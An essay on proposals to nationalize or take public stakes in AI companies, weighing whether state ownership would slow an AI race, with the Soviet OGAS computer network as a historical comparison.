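In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026), a public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to all Americans and later help finance healthcare, education and housing. Sanders argued that the public has a claim to the money because the companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and research. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that he based the proposal on the funds in which Norway and Alaska invest their oil wealth.

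In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. This is also a security argument, but it concerns the threat from the owners of American companies more than the threat from China.

President Trump has also taken an interest in public ownership of shares in AI companies. *Automatic for the people?*, by the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, described reports that officials had talked to Sam Altman and others about AI companies voluntarily giving the government some of their stock. Trump told reporters that it would almost be "a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

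*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests small non-voting stakes, which Kalash thinks could also help AI companies regain public trust.

Free-market writers object to all of this. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) denies that using humanity's past work puts a company in debt to the state. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution has led to similar calls for political control.

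The government's votes in AI companies would affect the speed of a race much more than its income from them. Under the Sanders plan, as Reason describes it, the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to "block decisions" that it considered bad for citizens, which it could use to stop a dangerous project. A stake without votes would give the government money when AI companies do well but no way to stop them. By June 2026, according to Dolan, the government's Intel stake had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, and Trump had said that he should have asked for more. A government with such a stake has a new reason to want the company to grow.

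### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging the labs would slow the race, and concludes that it would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might restrain separate companies anyway. Separate companies also have some reasons to be careful, such as wanting to look more responsible than their competitors.

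The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining the West's computers could increase the American lead, leaving more time to slow down later. But bureaucracy might erase this gain, and China might combine its own projects in response. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. This last problem seems especially serious, because the extra time would do little good if leaders were afraid to use it.

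Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the knowledge and motive to expose abuses, and a small group could more easily use the most advanced AI to seize control of the country. Forethought is very unsure of this, and says a well-designed single project could be better than badly regulated competition.

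In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more confident that a Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake. They imagine a compound in the American desert full of AI chips and leading researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and missiles could destroy it. China would have reason to fear the project whether the Americans kept control of their superintelligence or lost it, so it would probably try to sabotage the work before it succeeded.

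They expect such threats to produce a stalemate, in which each power holds back because its rivals could wreck its project. They consider burying the computers an impractical defence, because they estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build. They compare the stalemate to nuclear deterrence and want governments to maintain it deliberately, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences in 1972.

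Nuclear history gives this argument mixed support. Neither superpower attacked China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, and Soviet threats in 1969 led to a Chinese nuclear alert rather than stability. But the Stuxnet computer worm later sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, and a state would risk secret sabotage more readily than an air raid. A private lab close to superintelligence might also provoke an attack, but a national project with the stated aim of dominance would make American intentions much clearer.

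### The Soviet computer network

Few people in this debate seem to rely on the history of Soviet state industry. Aschenbrenner writes about the Manhattan Project and the wartime agreement between Britain and the United States to share atomic research. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the Cold War as a lesson about deterrence, not ownership. Forethought's analysis does not discuss the Soviet Union. Grunewald cited Soviet weapons to argue against blaming capitalism for haste, not to oppose a particular plan for public ownership. None of them compares a national AI project with OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network that is probably the closest precedent in civilian computing.

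Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, promoted OGAS (from the Russian for "all-state automated system") until he died in 1982. According to New East Digital Archive, he wanted to connect some 20,000 mainframe computers at major production sites to hundreds of regional centres, which would pass the data to a central one. Planners could then adjust their instructions as new information came in.

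The government never built the full network. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, it decided in 1970 not to fund the project, after eight years of work. The podcast *The History of Computing* (2020) recounts that the finance minister flatly refused, and that the proposal also ran into disputes between ministries.

Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, thinks it failed because of rivalry inside the Soviet state. He told the blog CaMP Anthropology that economic bureaucracies were free to pursue their own interest in the status quo, and described "mutinous ministries and institutional infighting". A network that let central authorities see what each factory was doing would have threatened officials who depended on controlling that information.

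Soviet officials had experience surviving reforms. Khrushchev replaced most industrial ministries with regional councils in 1957, but new state committees in Moscow then took over many of the ministries' old functions, according to Gerovitch (2008), an article on why the Soviet Union did not build a national computer network. By 1963 the bureaucracy that managed industry was no smaller than before the reform.

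Cost may explain part of the refusal. Twenty thousand mainframes would have been an enormous expense, and a finance minister might have turned them down even if he had no interest in protecting his ministry. Officials do not seem to have objected to computers as such, since Times Higher Education's review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* notes that local centres and industries benefited from using them. This fits Peters's explanation, because a ministry could keep control of its own computers but not of a national network.

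The United States did better with public money. The Pentagon paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began operating in 1969. The publisher's summary on the MIT Press Bookstore site reads, "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." ARPANET, a network of research computers, was much smaller than the planned OGAS, so its success does not show that the Americans could have built OGAS. But the comparison suggests that how a state manages a project matters at least as much as whether the state owns it.

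Peters himself drew a similar lesson, though about computer networks rather than plans to nationalize AI. OODA Loop's *How the Soviets invented the internet and why it didn't work* quotes him as writing that "supporting institutions often make all the difference" to new technology.

OGAS, Viktor Glushkov's plan for a national computer network, suggests that state ownership neither stopped Soviet organizations from competing nor guaranteed speed. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years and paid for rival moon rockets, but it never finished OGAS. Much of the difference seems to come from what its leaders wanted. Stalin put the bomb ahead of other ministries' plans, but nobody did the same for OGAS. A nationalized AI programme would therefore probably move fast if leaders saw it as a weapon, but it might get stuck in the bureaucracy if they saw it as a way to improve administration.

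Bureaucratic delay does not necessarily make a project more careful, though it might appeal to people who want AI to slow down. Officials who protect their own territory may block safety inspections as readily as new computers.

### Whether public ownership would slow a race

Nationalization could end the rivalry between American companies but worsen the one with China. The invented numbers below show how these effects combine in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where, as noted earlier, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity.

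| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies compete, and the nearest rival is American | 0.1 | 0.4 | 75% |
| They merge, and the nearest rival is Chinese | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% |
| They merge, and the two countries become more hostile | 0.3 | 1 | 70% |
| They merge, hostility rises and China closes part of the gap | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

The merger helps a great deal if China does not react. If hostility rises, most of the benefit disappears, and if China also speeds up, the merger does more harm than good. We don't know which case is most realistic, but the last two are more likely if the government presents the project as a race for national supremacy than if it presents it as a way to make AI safe.

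The best argument for public ownership is that a government could accept a delay that a company cannot. Suppose a faster schedule would earn an AI company an extra 10 but cause expected harm of 12, of which only 1 would fall on its shareholders. The shareholders would gain 9, so the company would speed up. A government that owned the company and counted all the harm would lose 2, so it would wait. It could also pay the staff out of taxes during the delay, whereas a private company might run out of money or lose its customers.

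The government's choice depends on what it counts. If it counted only the return on its shares, it would make the same choice as a private owner. If it counted all the harm but thought beating China was worth an extra 5, the faster schedule would be worth 3 overall, and it would still speed up.

Dividends could make the government less willing to slow AI development, because voters who received a yearly payment from AI would have a reason to oppose a pause. Norway and Alaska went on producing oil after they set up their funds. Sanders has separately called for a halt to building AI data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up". A halt would slow AI more directly than his fund would, and it would not require the government to own any shares.

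Supporters of public ownership can fairly object that Soviet citizens had no democratic control over state-owned industries. The villagers on the Techa could not vote out the people contaminating their river, and troop cuts depended on a leader like Gorbachev taking power. A public AI company might behave very differently under a government that faced elections and a free press. The Soviet record is therefore evidence against the claim that state ownership is enough to slow a race, but it is weak evidence about what democratic ownership would do.

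Democracies have also run secret weapons programmes, as at Hanford. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the people who run an AI project. Security is a main reason to create such a project, but strict secrecy would make it harder for voters to judge whether it was going too fast. The Sanders plan may have an advantage here, because companies with private shareholders and commercial customers would find it harder to hide all their work.

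A government could also slow AI companies without owning them. Forethought suggests that separate projects might need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable system. Public board members might learn more about a company than an outside regulator could, but they would still depend on its engineers to explain the risks, much as Soviet officials depended on rocket designers.

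None of these arrangements would bind China. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several countries. Such a project would address rivalry between states more directly if China took part. The Baruch Plan had a similar aim, and it failed partly over who would take the first step. If the United States and China could solve that problem for AI, they could probably also agree to slow down without nationalizing the companies.
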